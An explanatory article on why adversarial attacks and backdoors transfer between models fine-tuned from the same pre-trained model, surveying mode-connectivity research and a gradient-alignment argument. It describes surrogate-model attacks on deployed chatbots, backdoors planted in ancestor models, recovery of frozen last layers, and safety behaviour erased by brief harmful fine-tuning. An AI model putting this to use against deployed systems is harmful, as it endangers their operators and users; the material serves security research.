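# Landscape transferability: why attacks carry over between models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model

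## What landscape transferability means

Landscape transferability is the tendency of an attack on one AI model to work on another. Security researchers expect it to be strongest when both models were adapted from the same pre-trained model, a general-purpose network that many developers download and adapt to their own tasks. Companies usually keep their adapted models private, but an attacker may still be able to download a related public model, develop an attack on it, and try that attack on a company's chatbot.

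Guo, Xie and colleagues introduced the term "landscape transferability" in *Threats to Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), a survey of attacks on language models. In machine learning, "landscape" usually refers to the surface formed by a model's error as its weights or inputs change. The term could therefore suggest that related models have similar surfaces and so fail in the same places. Guo, Xie and colleagues do not argue for this claim, though it may be true. Testing it requires first specifying which models count as related and which surface to compare.

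### Ancestors and descendants

A developer pre-trains a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it does well at a generic task on a very large body of text or images. Language models commonly learn either to fill in words blanked out of a sentence, as BERT did, or to predict the next word from the words before it, as GPT models do. BERT is a Google model that much of the early security research used. Both tasks force the model to build internal representations, lists of numbers that encode what an input is about, and these are useful for many other tasks.

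Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples from one task, such as sorting complaints or answering guests' questions. It costs a fraction of what pre-training costs, which is why so many developers start from someone else's model. They can do it in several ways:

- Full fine-tuning updates every weight.
- Last-layer fine-tuning freezes most of the network and trains only the final layers, often a small classifier that the developer has added on top.
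- Low-rank adapters leave each original weight matrix W alone and add a correction to it, so that the model computes with W + BA. B and A are two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, the developer trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

A low rank restricts the directions in which the weights can move. It does not by itself keep the movement short.

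The pre-trained model is the ancestor, and every model fine-tuned from it is a descendant. Two descendants of one ancestor are siblings. Models are related through inherited weights. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, count a model as derived only if it takes over another model's weights before further training, merging or quantization (storing the weights at lower precision). Using the same architecture or code is not enough. Models that share a design but not their weights are therefore the natural comparison group for siblings. If attacks transfer between them as easily as between siblings, shared ancestry does not explain the transfer.

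Model families can be large and deep. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) reconstructed the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. One tree, rooted in IBM's Granite 3.1, holds 146 derivatives across five generations. The root had eighteen direct children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized copies, and only two of the eighteen had derivatives. The study also found that fine-tuned siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. This resemblance is in the models' metadata, such as licences, languages and task labels. It is not evidence for landscape transferability, because two models can carry the same labels and have very different weights.

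### How many models share an ancestor

Most fine-tuned models descend from a few model families. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. Alibaba's Qwen family was the base of 1% of new fine-tunes and other adaptations in January 2024 and 69% by February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. These figures rely on uploaders to declare the parent model, and they exclude derivatives with five downloads or fewer.

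The number of Qwen derivatives is still growing. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 on its platform in March 2026. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that put the figure at 151,448, or 2.6 times Meta's total, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones each day through the first seven months of the year. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news story on the platform's autumn report, says the count had passed 170,000 by the end of November, on a platform with more than three million public models.

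These numbers don't measure the risk directly, for two reasons. First, models in the same family don't necessarily share an ancestor. Lambert and Brand count 66 models in the Qwen3 series alone, at many sizes, and two products "built on Qwen" share an ancestor only if they started from the same model. Second, a model in a repository isn't necessarily used in a product. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads.

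The evidence for deployed products is patchier. A seven-month inquiry by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, published by their Republican chairs in November 2026, found that Chinese open-weight models are "already widely used across the American economy" and that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

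According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a news agency's account of the inquiry's findings, Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of its Qwen models summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls daily. The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families and had spent at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending data would not have revealed that they used these models. The two chairs were arguing against dependence on China, but a popular American model exposes the models fine-tuned from it to the same security problem.

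### The loss and its two landscapes

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's output is. If f(x; θ) is the output of a model with weights θ on an input x, and y is the correct answer, then the loss L(f(x; θ), y) is small when the model confidently gives the right answer and large when it confidently gives a wrong one. Since the loss depends on both the weights and the input, it can be viewed as a surface over the weights or as a surface over the inputs.

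The weight landscape holds the data fixed and varies the weights. For n training examples its height at θ is the average loss

J(θ) = (1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

Every point on this surface is a complete model. Training moves downhill on it. An algorithm computes the gradient of J with respect to θ, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and takes a small step the other way. Fine-tuning starts at the ancestor's weights but on a different surface from the one used in pre-training, because the examples have changed and often the task has too. Two siblings trained for different tasks therefore start from the same weights on different surfaces.

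The input landscape shows how one model's loss varies with its input when its weights are fixed. Each point x is a possible input, such as an image, and the height there is L(f(x; θ), y). Each model has its own landscape, and attackers try to move uphill on it by changing the input. The gradient of the loss with respect to x gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) writes this gradient as ∇ₓL(x, y).

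"Similar landscapes" can therefore mean two different things. Two models can be close together on a weight landscape, perhaps with no region of high loss between them. One version of this is called linear mode connectivity, where the loss stays low all along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Or the models' input landscapes can rise and fall in the same places. Only similarity of the input landscapes bears directly on whether an altered image that fools one model will fool the other. Closeness in weights could explain that similarity, because a small enough change to θ barely changes f, and so barely changes the input landscape. But the definitions don't guarantee that fine-tuning makes only small changes to θ.

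### Attacks, and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although to a person it still looks ordinary. The attacker looks for a small change r such that the model labels x correctly and x + r incorrectly. In the best-known case, which Wiyatno and colleagues reproduce, an image classifier recognises a photograph of a panda, but labels it a gibbon with high confidence after a change to the pixels too faint to notice. Because text is made of discrete words, it can't be changed this faintly, so attacks on language models swap words for near-synonyms or paraphrase sentences, and aim to keep the meaning intact for a human reader.

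A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual word. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor. Planting one requires tampering with the training data or the weights beforehand. Adversarial examples, by contrast, exploit weaknesses that nobody planted, so an attacker can look for them after an honest developer has released a model that no one has tampered with.

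How hard an attack is depends on the attacker's access. A white-box attacker has the target's weights and can compute the gradient ∇ₓL exactly. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor any knowledge of how the developer made the model, and can at most send inputs and observe outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, typically of which pre-trained model the target was fine-tuned from. Anyone who has read about the House inquiry has this kind of knowledge about Airbnb, because the family of its models is public, though the exact version and the fine-tuned weights are not.

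An attacker without the target's weights can run a white-box attack on a surrogate, a stand-in model whose weights the attacker does have, and submit the resulting inputs to the target. Guo and colleagues discuss this as a black-box attack and add that it works best when the surrogate and target come from the same pre-trained model. But an attacker who deliberately chooses such a surrogate must know the target's ancestor, which makes the attacker grey-box. Much of the literature uses "black-box" just as loosely, and a transfer rate from a "black-box" experiment may assume information that a real attacker would have to discover or guess. Because derivatives are so concentrated in a few families, an attacker has a fair chance of guessing the right family, though guessing the exact model is harder.

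Transferability is usually measured by the transfer success rate, the share of attack inputs made on a surrogate that also succeed on the target. Papers differ on the denominator. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images, 800 of them fool the surrogate, and 400 of those 800 also fool the target. The rate is 50% if the denominator is the 800 images that fooled the surrogate and 40% if it is all 1,000. If the target also makes mistakes on unaltered images, both rates include some images it would have misclassified anyway.

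### The two kinds of transferability

Guo and colleagues organise their survey around the path a language model takes from its publisher to its users. This path involves three parties, each with its own opportunities for attack.

| Stage | Who is in charge | Attacker in the survey | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Model publisher | A malicious publisher | Plant a backdoor in the ancestor before others download it |
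| Fine-tuning | Service provider | A provider who does the job properly but pries | Recover private information about training or user texts from the model's internal representations |
| Use | Service provider, answering users' queries | A malicious user | Submit adversarial examples, extract training data, or copy the model |

The survey excludes attacks in which a service provider plants a backdoor while fine-tuning. A footnote explains that, for the provider's own model, this is no different from attacking any standalone model. The survey does not discuss whether such a backdoor could also affect a sibling model.

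The survey by Guo and colleagues defines landscape transferability as the possibility that an attack on one downstream model also works on another, even if the two models perform different tasks. For example, an adversarial input that fools a translation model may also mislead a summarisation model. They write that transferability is "even higher" when both models are fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, though they do not say by how much. They conclude that building on pre-trained models can worsen the security of language applications.

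Portrait transferability means that a pre-trained model's representations carry over into the models fine-tuned from it. Pre-training is meant to achieve this, but anything a malicious publisher has planted in those representations may carry over too. The survey states that such a backdoor "cannot be removed during the fine-tuning process", which is a strong claim to make about every backdoor and every fine-tuning method.

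The survey attributes theft of models and data, as well as adversarial examples, to landscape transferability. In one of its cases, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues studied service providers who freeze a public language model and train only a new last layer. An attacker who knows which public model was used can run it and compute, for any text, the representation that goes into the secret layer. The provider's answers reveal the layer's output, so the attacker can recover the layer algebraically. This works only if the frozen part is exactly the public model, and it would fail if the provider had fine-tuned all the weights.

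### What the survey leaves loose

The survey defines landscape transferability entirely by outcome, as an attack made on one model working on another, and never connects the term to either kind of loss surface. This definition is adequate as a label for something attackers can exploit, but it would be circular as an explanation, because saying that an attack transferred owing to high landscape transferability only repeats that it transferred. Guo and colleagues do offer a reason in their introduction, which is that models descended from one ancestor share similar representations of language. But portrait transferability also consists of shared representations. The two kinds then have the same cause and differ in how the models are related, as siblings in landscape transferability and as ancestor and descendant in portrait transferability.

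The survey also reports no experiments of its own. Its evidence is a table of published attacks, each labelled with the kind of transferability that is supposed to help it, and the labels are applied loosely. Of the 17 entries on adversarial examples, 15 are labelled "landscape". One of them is TextFooler, which finds the words that matter most to a model's prediction and replaces them until the prediction changes. As the survey describes it, the attack involves only one model. The survey gives the same label to work by Carlini and colleagues, who extracted training data from publicly available language models, again without involving a second model. So the number of "landscape" entries is a poor measure of how often attacks transfer between models.

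The labels for backdoors are similarly loose. All seven backdoor entries are labeled "portrait", as one would expect for something that a publisher plants in an ancestor model. Three are also labeled "landscape", with no explanation of what the second label adds. The table and the text disagree about a backdoor by Shen and colleagues, which ties the trigger to a chosen internal representation instead of a particular answer. The table labels it only "portrait", but the text credits "landscape transferability between different models".

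Some attacks fit neither definition well. For example, an attacker can download the ancestor, compute adversarial examples on it, and send them to a descendant. This differs from the backdoor case that the survey uses to illustrate portrait transferability, because nobody has planted anything. It doesn't fit landscape transferability well either, because no sibling is involved. It may still be the most convenient option for an attacker, since the ancestor is the only model in the family certain to be public.

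Pulling these cases apart leaves three questions, and they need different kinds of evidence.

1. Do relatives stay close in their weights after fine-tuning? This concerns the weight landscape, and researchers can answer it by comparing models directly, without attacking anything.
2. Do relatives share weak inputs? This concerns their input landscapes. The test is to make adversarial examples on one model and try them on another, with unrelated models of similar design as the comparison.
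3. Do backdoors travel by the same route? A backdoor in the ancestor is already in the weights from which every descendant starts, so its survival depends on whether fine-tuning erases it, and siblings could inherit it even if they shared no natural weak inputs at all. A backdoor that someone plants in one sibling after the family has split has no such inheritance to rely on. It would need some other way across.

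## How close fine-tuned models stay in their weights

Two models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model start from identical weights and then train separately, often on different data. The simplest measure of how far apart they end up is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their weights. Distance alone is hard to interpret because a model may still work after a large weight change in one direction but fail after a small change in another. Most studies therefore also check whether a region of high loss separates the two models in weight space.

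### The straight line between two models

Researchers explore that landscape by mixing the models. If w₁ and w₂ are two sets of weights for the same architecture, linear interpolation gives the models

w(a) = (1 − a)·w₁ + a·w₂, for a between 0 and 1.

At a = 0 this is the first model, at a = 1 the second, and at a = 0.5 every weight is the average of the two. Researchers can test each mix without training it further. The loss barrier is how far the loss along this line rises above the weighted average of the losses at its two ends:

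barrier = max over a of [ L((1 − a)·w₁ + a·w₂) − ((1 − a)·L(w₁) + a·L(w₂)) ].

Suppose the two models have losses of 0.20 and 0.24, so that the weighted average of their losses at the halfway point is 0.22. If the halfway model has a loss of 0.23, only 0.01 above that average, and no other point on the line does much worse, the two models are linearly mode connected. If the halfway model instead has a loss of 0.90, it is 0.68 above the average, and averaging the weights of two good models has produced a bad one.

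The test can indicate whether two models are related only if the path between them is straight, because researchers can often join unrelated models by a curved path of low loss. Defenders can use such curves to repair tampered models. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, built curved paths between image generators trained from different random starts by moving a few layers at a time and retraining after each move. They note that a straight line of low loss usually requires either shared early training or deliberately realigning the weights.

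Realignment helps because a network's hidden units can be reordered without changing what the network computes. Two models trained from different random starts may learn similar features but store them in different places, in which case averaging their weights blends unrelated features. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model avoid this problem at the outset because they inherit the same units in the same places.

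### Shared training before the split

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested how much training two image classifiers must share before error stays low along the straight line between their weights. They trained a network for some number of steps, copied it, and finished training both copies on the same images, with different random orders and alterations such as crops. They then measured the error at 30 points along the line between the finished copies.

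When the copies shared only their initial random weights, the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest, which recognised handwritten digits. Copies that split later in training ended up connected. ResNet-20, a small network trained on the CIFAR-10 image set, needed 3% of its training before the split, and ResNet-50, a larger one trained on ImageNet, needed 20%. A late split left less time for separate training, but that did not explain the result. Frankle and colleagues got the same result on the two networks they checked when they gave every pair of copies a full-length run after the split.

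Their measure of a barrier differs slightly from the one above, because they subtracted the plain average of the two end errors from the highest error along the path. They counted a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier. The difference between the measures matters when one model is much better than the other. For example, if the end losses are 0.20 and 0.60 and the loss changes linearly between them, it never exceeds the weighted average, but its highest value, 0.60, is 0.20 above the plain average of 0.40.

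### Fine-tuned image models

The copies in that experiment kept training on one task, whereas fine-tuned models switch to new data. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested whether models stay connected after the switch. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet separately on photographs, clip art, quick sketches and chest X-rays. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on the same images from random weights.

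Two models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model on the same images generally had no barrier between them, and some mixes of their weights did slightly better than either model. Pairs trained from scratch had clear barriers, even when both models had started from the same random weights.

| Images used for training | Two siblings | Two models trained from scratch | A descendant and its ancestor |
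|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 | 165 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 | 157 |
| Sketches | 219 | 777 | 195 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 | 237 |

On the first three sets of images, siblings were about four times closer to each other than the models trained from scratch were. On chest X-rays the difference in distance was much smaller, but only the pair trained from scratch had a barrier between them. Distance alone therefore doesn't determine whether two models are connected.

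The distances also show that siblings trained on the same images move partly in the same direction. The two clip-art models each ended about 157 from the ancestor. If they had moved at right angles, they would have ended about 222 apart, but they were 178 apart. The chest X-ray siblings ended closer to each other than to their ancestor. For an attacker, a sibling trained for the same task may therefore be a closer substitute for the target model than the public ancestor is.

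Neyshabur and colleagues say that connected models lie in the same basin, a term they define more strictly than most. A basin is a convex set of weights, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The loss must be nearly constant inside the basin and rise outside it. For the two photograph models, the error rate in the basin averaged 21.1% and typically deviated from that average by less than 0.4 percentage points. Pairs trained from scratch did not share a basin at any reasonable tolerance.

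The siblings also resembled each other internally. Neyshabur and colleagues compared the features that models computed from the same X-rays, using a scale from near 0 (unrelated) to 1 (matching). Siblings scored 0.82 in the first main block of layers and 0.16 in the last, while models trained from scratch scored 0.01 and 0.04. Most of the inherited resemblance was therefore in the layers near the input, which detect general features such as edges and textures. Siblings also made more of the same mistakes on ordinary test images.

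### Language models

In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Qin, Qian and colleagues ran similar tests on text. They mainly used T5, a Google language model, and fine-tuned pairs of copies on tasks such as MNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The copies in each pair differed in one thing, such as the order of the training examples or a little random noise added to the starting weights. They then tested 24 mixes of the two copies' weights along the line between them.

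Pairs of fully fine-tuned models stayed well connected after 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 training steps. They also stayed connected when Qin and colleagues trained each model on a different half of the MNLI data, so the connection didn't depend on both models memorising the same examples. Connectivity weakened when one model trained for much longer than the other.

The exception was adapter tuning, which freezes the pre-trained model and trains small new modules inserted between its layers. When two sets of modules started from different random values, performance dropped sharply midway along the line between them, probably because the modules had no shared starting point, even though the rest of the model was identical. Low-rank adapters have a different design, so this result may not apply to them. Qin and colleagues set no numerical threshold for good connectivity because they considered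 their results clear without one.

Developers often update a model by pre-training it further, so some fine-tuned models come from the old version and others from the new one. Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*, imitated this with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They continued its pre-training on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news in turn. They then fine-tuned the original and the updated versions to classify relations between chemicals and proteins. When they mixed the weights of the fine-tuned original with those of each fine-tuned update, the resulting models performed almost as well as the two they were mixed from, with a small dip around the halfway point.

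They also pre-trained a second RoBERTa from scratch, with the same design as the original but none of its weights. Here performance fell sharply along the line. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) reports the same failure for DistilGPT-2 and GPT-C4, which were pre-trained separately. Every mix of the two failed at basic language tasks. Fine-tuned models are connected because they inherit the same pre-trained weights, not just because they share a design.

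### Siblings trained for different tasks

The evidence so far concerns models fine-tuned on the same task. Models fine-tuned on different tasks often have different output layers. A sentiment classifier may have two outputs and a complaint sorter twenty, so their output layers can't be averaged. Even if the number of outputs matched, the first output might mean "positive" in one model and "refund" in the other. Researchers can therefore compare only the layers that both models inherited from the pre-trained model. Chatbots are easier to compare because they usually keep the pre-trained model's output layer, which scores every possible next piece of text.

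The loss barrier is also less informative when two models are fine-tuned on different tasks, because each does well on its own task and badly on the other's. In 2022, Qin and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on MNLI and on a film-review task. Each model scored near chance on the task it had not learned, so the two were not connected in the usual sense. But longer pre-training brought the good regions for the two tasks closer together. After 60,000 steps, the team found no stretch of the line between the two models' weights where a mix failed at both tasks.

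Gueta and colleagues (2023) measured the distances between 95 fully fine-tuned language models and found loose clusters within three broad types of task, according to *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024). The introduction to their study appears in *NovBench* (2026), a test of how well language models judge the novelty of papers. According to that introduction, models fine-tuned on the same data were closest to each other, models fine-tuned on the same task also clustered, and models fine-tuned on general language tasks fell within a limited region around the pre-trained model.

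*Model Stock* (2024) found that the distances of fine-tuned models from their common centre varied by less than 0.1% of the average distance, so the models lay on a thin shell. They tended to sit at the edge of the region of low test error, with good models closer to the centre. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model can therefore share a region and still lie on opposite sides of it.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, avoided the problem of different tasks by comparing internal features instead of losses. Let f(w) be the features that a given layer computes from an input when the model has weights w. They found that

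f((1 − a)·w₁ + a·w₂) ≈ (1 − a)·f(w₁) + a·f(w₂).

Mixing the weights of two siblings has nearly the same effect as running both models and mixing their features. Zhou and colleagues call this cross-task linearity. The siblings' features clearly differed, so the result is not a trivial consequence of the features being almost identical. The relation held for image and text models, including pairs whose losses were not connected.

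Cross-task linearity grew stronger with more pre-training and when the fine-tuning data resembled the pre-training data. The length of fine-tuning and the similarity of the two models' tasks made little difference. This suggests that the linearity comes mostly from the shared pre-trained model, and that a translation model and a summariser fine-tuned from the same model could have it too. But Zhou and colleagues measured it only on ordinary inputs from the two models' own tasks, and an attacker would send altered inputs.

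### Large language models

Most of these experiments are dated, because they used image classifiers and small language models, whereas companies now fine-tune models with billions of weights. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) includes a test at this larger scale. It mixes Meta's Llama-2-7B with two models fine-tuned from it, Meta's chat version and the chatbot Vicuna, to make 36 new models. It describes each model's behaviour by the probabilities the model assigns to a set of texts. Models with similar weights also behaved similarly, with no sudden changes in behaviour between the three originals.

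Another 2025 study, *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight*, looked for traces of ancestry in models' weights. It fine-tuned large models with low-rank adapters and tracked two summaries of their weights. The first, the spread of the values in each matrix, quickly changed to reflect the new training data. The second, which captures how the main directions of variation in each matrix group together, differed markedly between model families but stayed as it was in the ancestor, at least with these adapters.

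*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the weight landscape in large models. The researchers took one model at a time, moved its weights in a chosen direction, and tracked its scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. They did not compare models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model. The models they tested included versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with seven or eight billion weights.

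As the weights moved further in random directions, the models' scores barely changed at first and then collapsed. The mathematics score of the seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model stayed at 0.84 under random changes with a scale of up to 0.0015 per weight. Its coding score declined more gradually, from 0.88 to 0.80 at a scale of 0.003, then fell to 0.11 at 0.0055 and to zero at 0.006. Larger models could be changed more before their scores collapsed. The basin was barely visible in a model with half a billion weights, while a model with 32 billion had one nearly twice as wide as the seven-billion-weight model's.

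When Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction, the change of a given size that did the most damage, even the smallest step they tried destroyed the model's abilities. This is compatible with the finding for random directions because a model with billions of weights has an enormous number of directions, and a random one almost never points along the few that do serious harm.

Chen and colleagues tested fine-tuning directions separately from random ones, because fine-tuning does not move a model's weights at random. Moving a Qwen model's weights toward its official long-document version was about as safe as moving them in a random direction. The basin was narrower in the direction of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of instructions that differed from the original training data. Ten steps of fine-tuning on deliberately harmful examples destroyed the model's safety behaviour but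 left its mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact. Two models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model can therefore stay alike in most of their abilities and differ greatly in one.

The flat floor of the basin appears only when researchers score answers as right or wrong. If they measure the likelihood that the model assigns to the correct text, the landscape is a smooth slope. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, and a change in its weights lowers this to 60%. The model still picks the right answer, so its score does not change, but its loss rises from about 0.11 to 0.51. Chen and colleagues argue that this threshold effect does not fully explain the basin, because the models often reworded their answers and still reached the right result. Even so, a flat benchmark score does not show that the loss is flat, and many attacks on language models use the loss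 as a guide.

### What a large basin guarantees

Chen and colleagues also prove that a larger basin limits the harm that fine-tuning can do. Let S(w) be the model's score on a benchmark, between 0 and 1. Now add random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, and let S̄(w) be the average score over many draws of the noise. If fine-tuning moves the weights from w₀ to w₁, then

S̄(w₁) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(S̄(w₀)) − ‖w₁ − w₀‖ / σ ),

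where ‖w₁ − w₀‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the average score starts at 0.90, a move of length σ cannot push it below 0.61, and a move of length 2σ cannot push it below 0.24. The result covers every direction, including the worst one. A wider basin allows a larger σ at the same starting score, and so protects against longer moves.

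The guarantee has two major limits. It applies to the average over noisy copies of the model, but developers normally deploy the model without noise. It also covers only very short moves in the weights. The paper's main text gives σ as 0.003 for the Qwen model. A move of that length, spread evenly over seven billion weights, changes each weight by about 0.00000004. A single step of Adam, a common training algorithm, at a learning rate of 0.00001 moves such a model by roughly 0.8, which is hundreds of times farther. An appendix gives σ as 0.03, but a range ten times as long would still not cover one step.

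The better evidence that ordinary fine-tuning stays within the basin therefore comes from experiments. Chen and colleagues pre-trained a small GPT-2 model while adding noise to its weights, which widened its basin. When they later fine-tuned the model, it lost less of its earlier ability. They expect the same result at larger scales but have not shown it.

The argument also applies to altered inputs. A language model first uses an embedding matrix to convert each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers. Changing a token changes this list, and a suitable change to the matrix could have the same effect. A model that tolerates small changes to its weights should therefore also tolerate some small changes to its input. The bound has the same form, with the distance between the old and new token embeddings replacing the distance between the weights.

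Chen and colleagues call this part heuristic. It considers only the model's first layer and again concerns the average over noisy copies. It works for tokens whose embeddings are very close, such as the same word with and without a space before it, but only a small fraction of substitutions are that minor. It doesn't cover attacks that change how the text divides into tokens, such as random capitalisation. Attacks that swap whole words or add a long string of text could easily fall outside it too.

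### When relatives separate

Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model don't always end up in the same loss basin. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal et al., 2022) compared classifiers fine-tuned from the same BERT model on the same data. On each of the three tasks, including MNLI, some pairs of models had large loss barriers between them. The models formed clusters and were linearly connected only to others in the same cluster.

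Models in different clusters also solved the task differently. On unfamiliar MNLI-style examples, the models in one cluster behaved as if word order did not matter, so they might conclude that "the lawyer called the doctor" follows from "the doctor called the lawyer". The models in another cluster relied on rules of thumb about sentence structure. Ordinary test accuracy would not necessarily reveal this difference, but an attacker could easily build inputs that fool the models in one cluster and not those in the other.

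This result seems to conflict with the good connectivity that Qin and colleagues found on MNLI. The two groups used different models, which may fully explain the conflict. Qin and colleagues may also have missed clusters because they averaged over only three runs per experiment, too few to reveal clusters reliably. Either way, nobody can assume that two siblings are connected without checking that pair.

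The fine-tuning settings also matter. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) pre-trained image classifiers on pictures with a small added box whose position indicated the correct label. The models learned to use the box. They were then fine-tuned on pictures without boxes, at several learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each training step.

At small and medium learning rates, the descendant generally stayed linearly connected to its ancestor and continued to rely on the box. In one experiment, 60% of the pre-training pictures had boxes, and the fine-tuning set contained 2,500 clean pictures. The descendant classified 75.7% of clean pictures correctly, but only 23.6% of pictures with a randomly placed box. When the researchers replaced the picture and kept the box, the descendant gave the answer the box indicated 83.4% of the time. At a large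 learning rate, a barrier appeared between ancestor and descendant, and the descendant learned to ignore the box.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a weakness can survive fine-tuning, although Lubana and colleagues planted the shortcut themselves and made it unusually easy to learn. It also suggests that developers could remove an inherited weakness by training more aggressively, but large learning rates are likely to distort the useful features learned in pre-training, which are the reason to start from a pre-trained model.

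### What closeness in weights leaves open

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight path of low loss connects two models, even after realignment, the models must rely on different features of the input. They prove this for a simple network and support it with experiments on larger ones. They do not claim the reverse, that connected models rely on the same features. Qin and colleagues (2023) likewise warn that two models can be closely connected in their weights without processing text in similar ways.

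The reverse claim can fail because a loss barrier is averaged over ordinary inputs, which don't include adversarial examples. For example, two small classifiers might each take two numbers, x and y, compute a score, and answer "yes" if the score is positive. Model A's score is x + 5y and model B's is x − 5y. In all the ordinary data y is zero, so A, B and every mix of them give a score of x. The barrier between A and B is therefore zero, and by this test they share a basin.

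Now an attacker takes the input x = 1, y = 0, which both models answer with "yes", and lowers y to −0.3. Model A's score falls to −0.5 and its answer changes to "no", while model B's score rises to 2.5. Any change to y that pushes A towards a mistake pushes B away from one, because the gradients of their scores with respect to y point in opposite directions. Siblings would be unlikely to end up like this, because fine-tuning on data where y is always zero gives no reason to change the weight on y. Both would keep the ancestor's weight and the weakness that comes with it.

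## Why nearby weights lead to shared weak inputs

Similar weights help an attacker only if they make two models respond similarly to altered inputs. A short mathematical argument shows that they should when both models were fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model on the same task, provided fine-tuning has not moved them too far apart. The argument compares the models' input gradients, the directions in which changing the input increases the loss fastest. If two models have nearly the same gradient at an image, a small change that hurts one will also hurt the other.

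### From close weights to close gradients

Take an input x with the correct answer y, and two siblings with weights w₁ and w₂. Their input gradients are

g₁ = ∇ₓL(f(x; w₁), y) and g₂ = ∇ₓL(f(x; w₂), y).

The attacker holds model 1 and wants to fool model 2. Suppose that the gradient changes smoothly with the weights, so that for some constant K

‖g₁ − g₂‖ ≤ K · ‖w₁ − w₂‖.

Suppose also that the siblings are close enough for the right-hand side to be at most r‖g₂‖, where r is below 1. Drawn as arrows from the same origin, g₁ must then end inside a ball of radius r‖g₂‖ around the tip of g₂. The widest angle θ between the two arrows occurs when g₁ just grazes the ball, and the sine of that angle is r. So

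cos θ ≥ √(1 − r²).

The attacker changes the input by a small step of length ε along g₁. If the loss is roughly linear near x, this raises model 2's loss by about ε‖g₂‖cos θ. The best step of the same length, along g₂, would raise it by about ε‖g₂‖. The transferred step therefore achieves a fraction cos θ of the largest possible increase, which is at least 80% when r = 0.6.

For example, let g₂ = (1, 0) and g₁ = (0.64, 0.48). Their difference has length 0.6, and the cosine of the angle between them is exactly 0.8. A step of length 0.1 along g₁ raises model 2's loss by 0.08, while the best step of that length would raise it by 0.10. If r is greater than 1, the guarantee no longer holds, because g₁ may point away from g₂.

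The weak point is K, which is unknown for real networks and may be huge. The two clip-art siblings that Neyshabur and colleagues measured had weights 178 apart, so r = 0.6 would require K to be below 0.0034‖g₂‖. Moving the weights by one unit could then change the gradient by no more than about a third of a percent of its length. Many image classifiers are built from units that switch abruptly on and off, so their gradients can jump, in which case no finite K exists. Chen and colleagues found that a tiny step in the worst direction destroys a language model's abilities, which also suggests that a K covering every direction would be too large to be useful.

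But the argument requires only that the two models' gradients differ little, so K doesn't have to hold for every direction. Fine-tuning also rarely moves weights in the worst direction. A researcher with both models can compute the cosine between their gradients without K.

### What the cosine predicts

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives the same cosine without assuming that the models are related. It compares how much a transferred step raises the target's loss with how much a white-box step of the same Euclidean length does. If the loss is linear in the input, the ratio equals the cosine between the two models' gradients, which the paper calls gradient alignment.

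Their analysis includes two other factors. One is the size of the target's gradient, since a target with a steep loss is easier to attack from any surrogate. The other is how much the surrogate's loss would change if the surrogate were trained on a different sample of the same kind of data. If that loss is jagged and unstable, an attack on the surrogate may reach a local maximum that the target's loss doesn't have.

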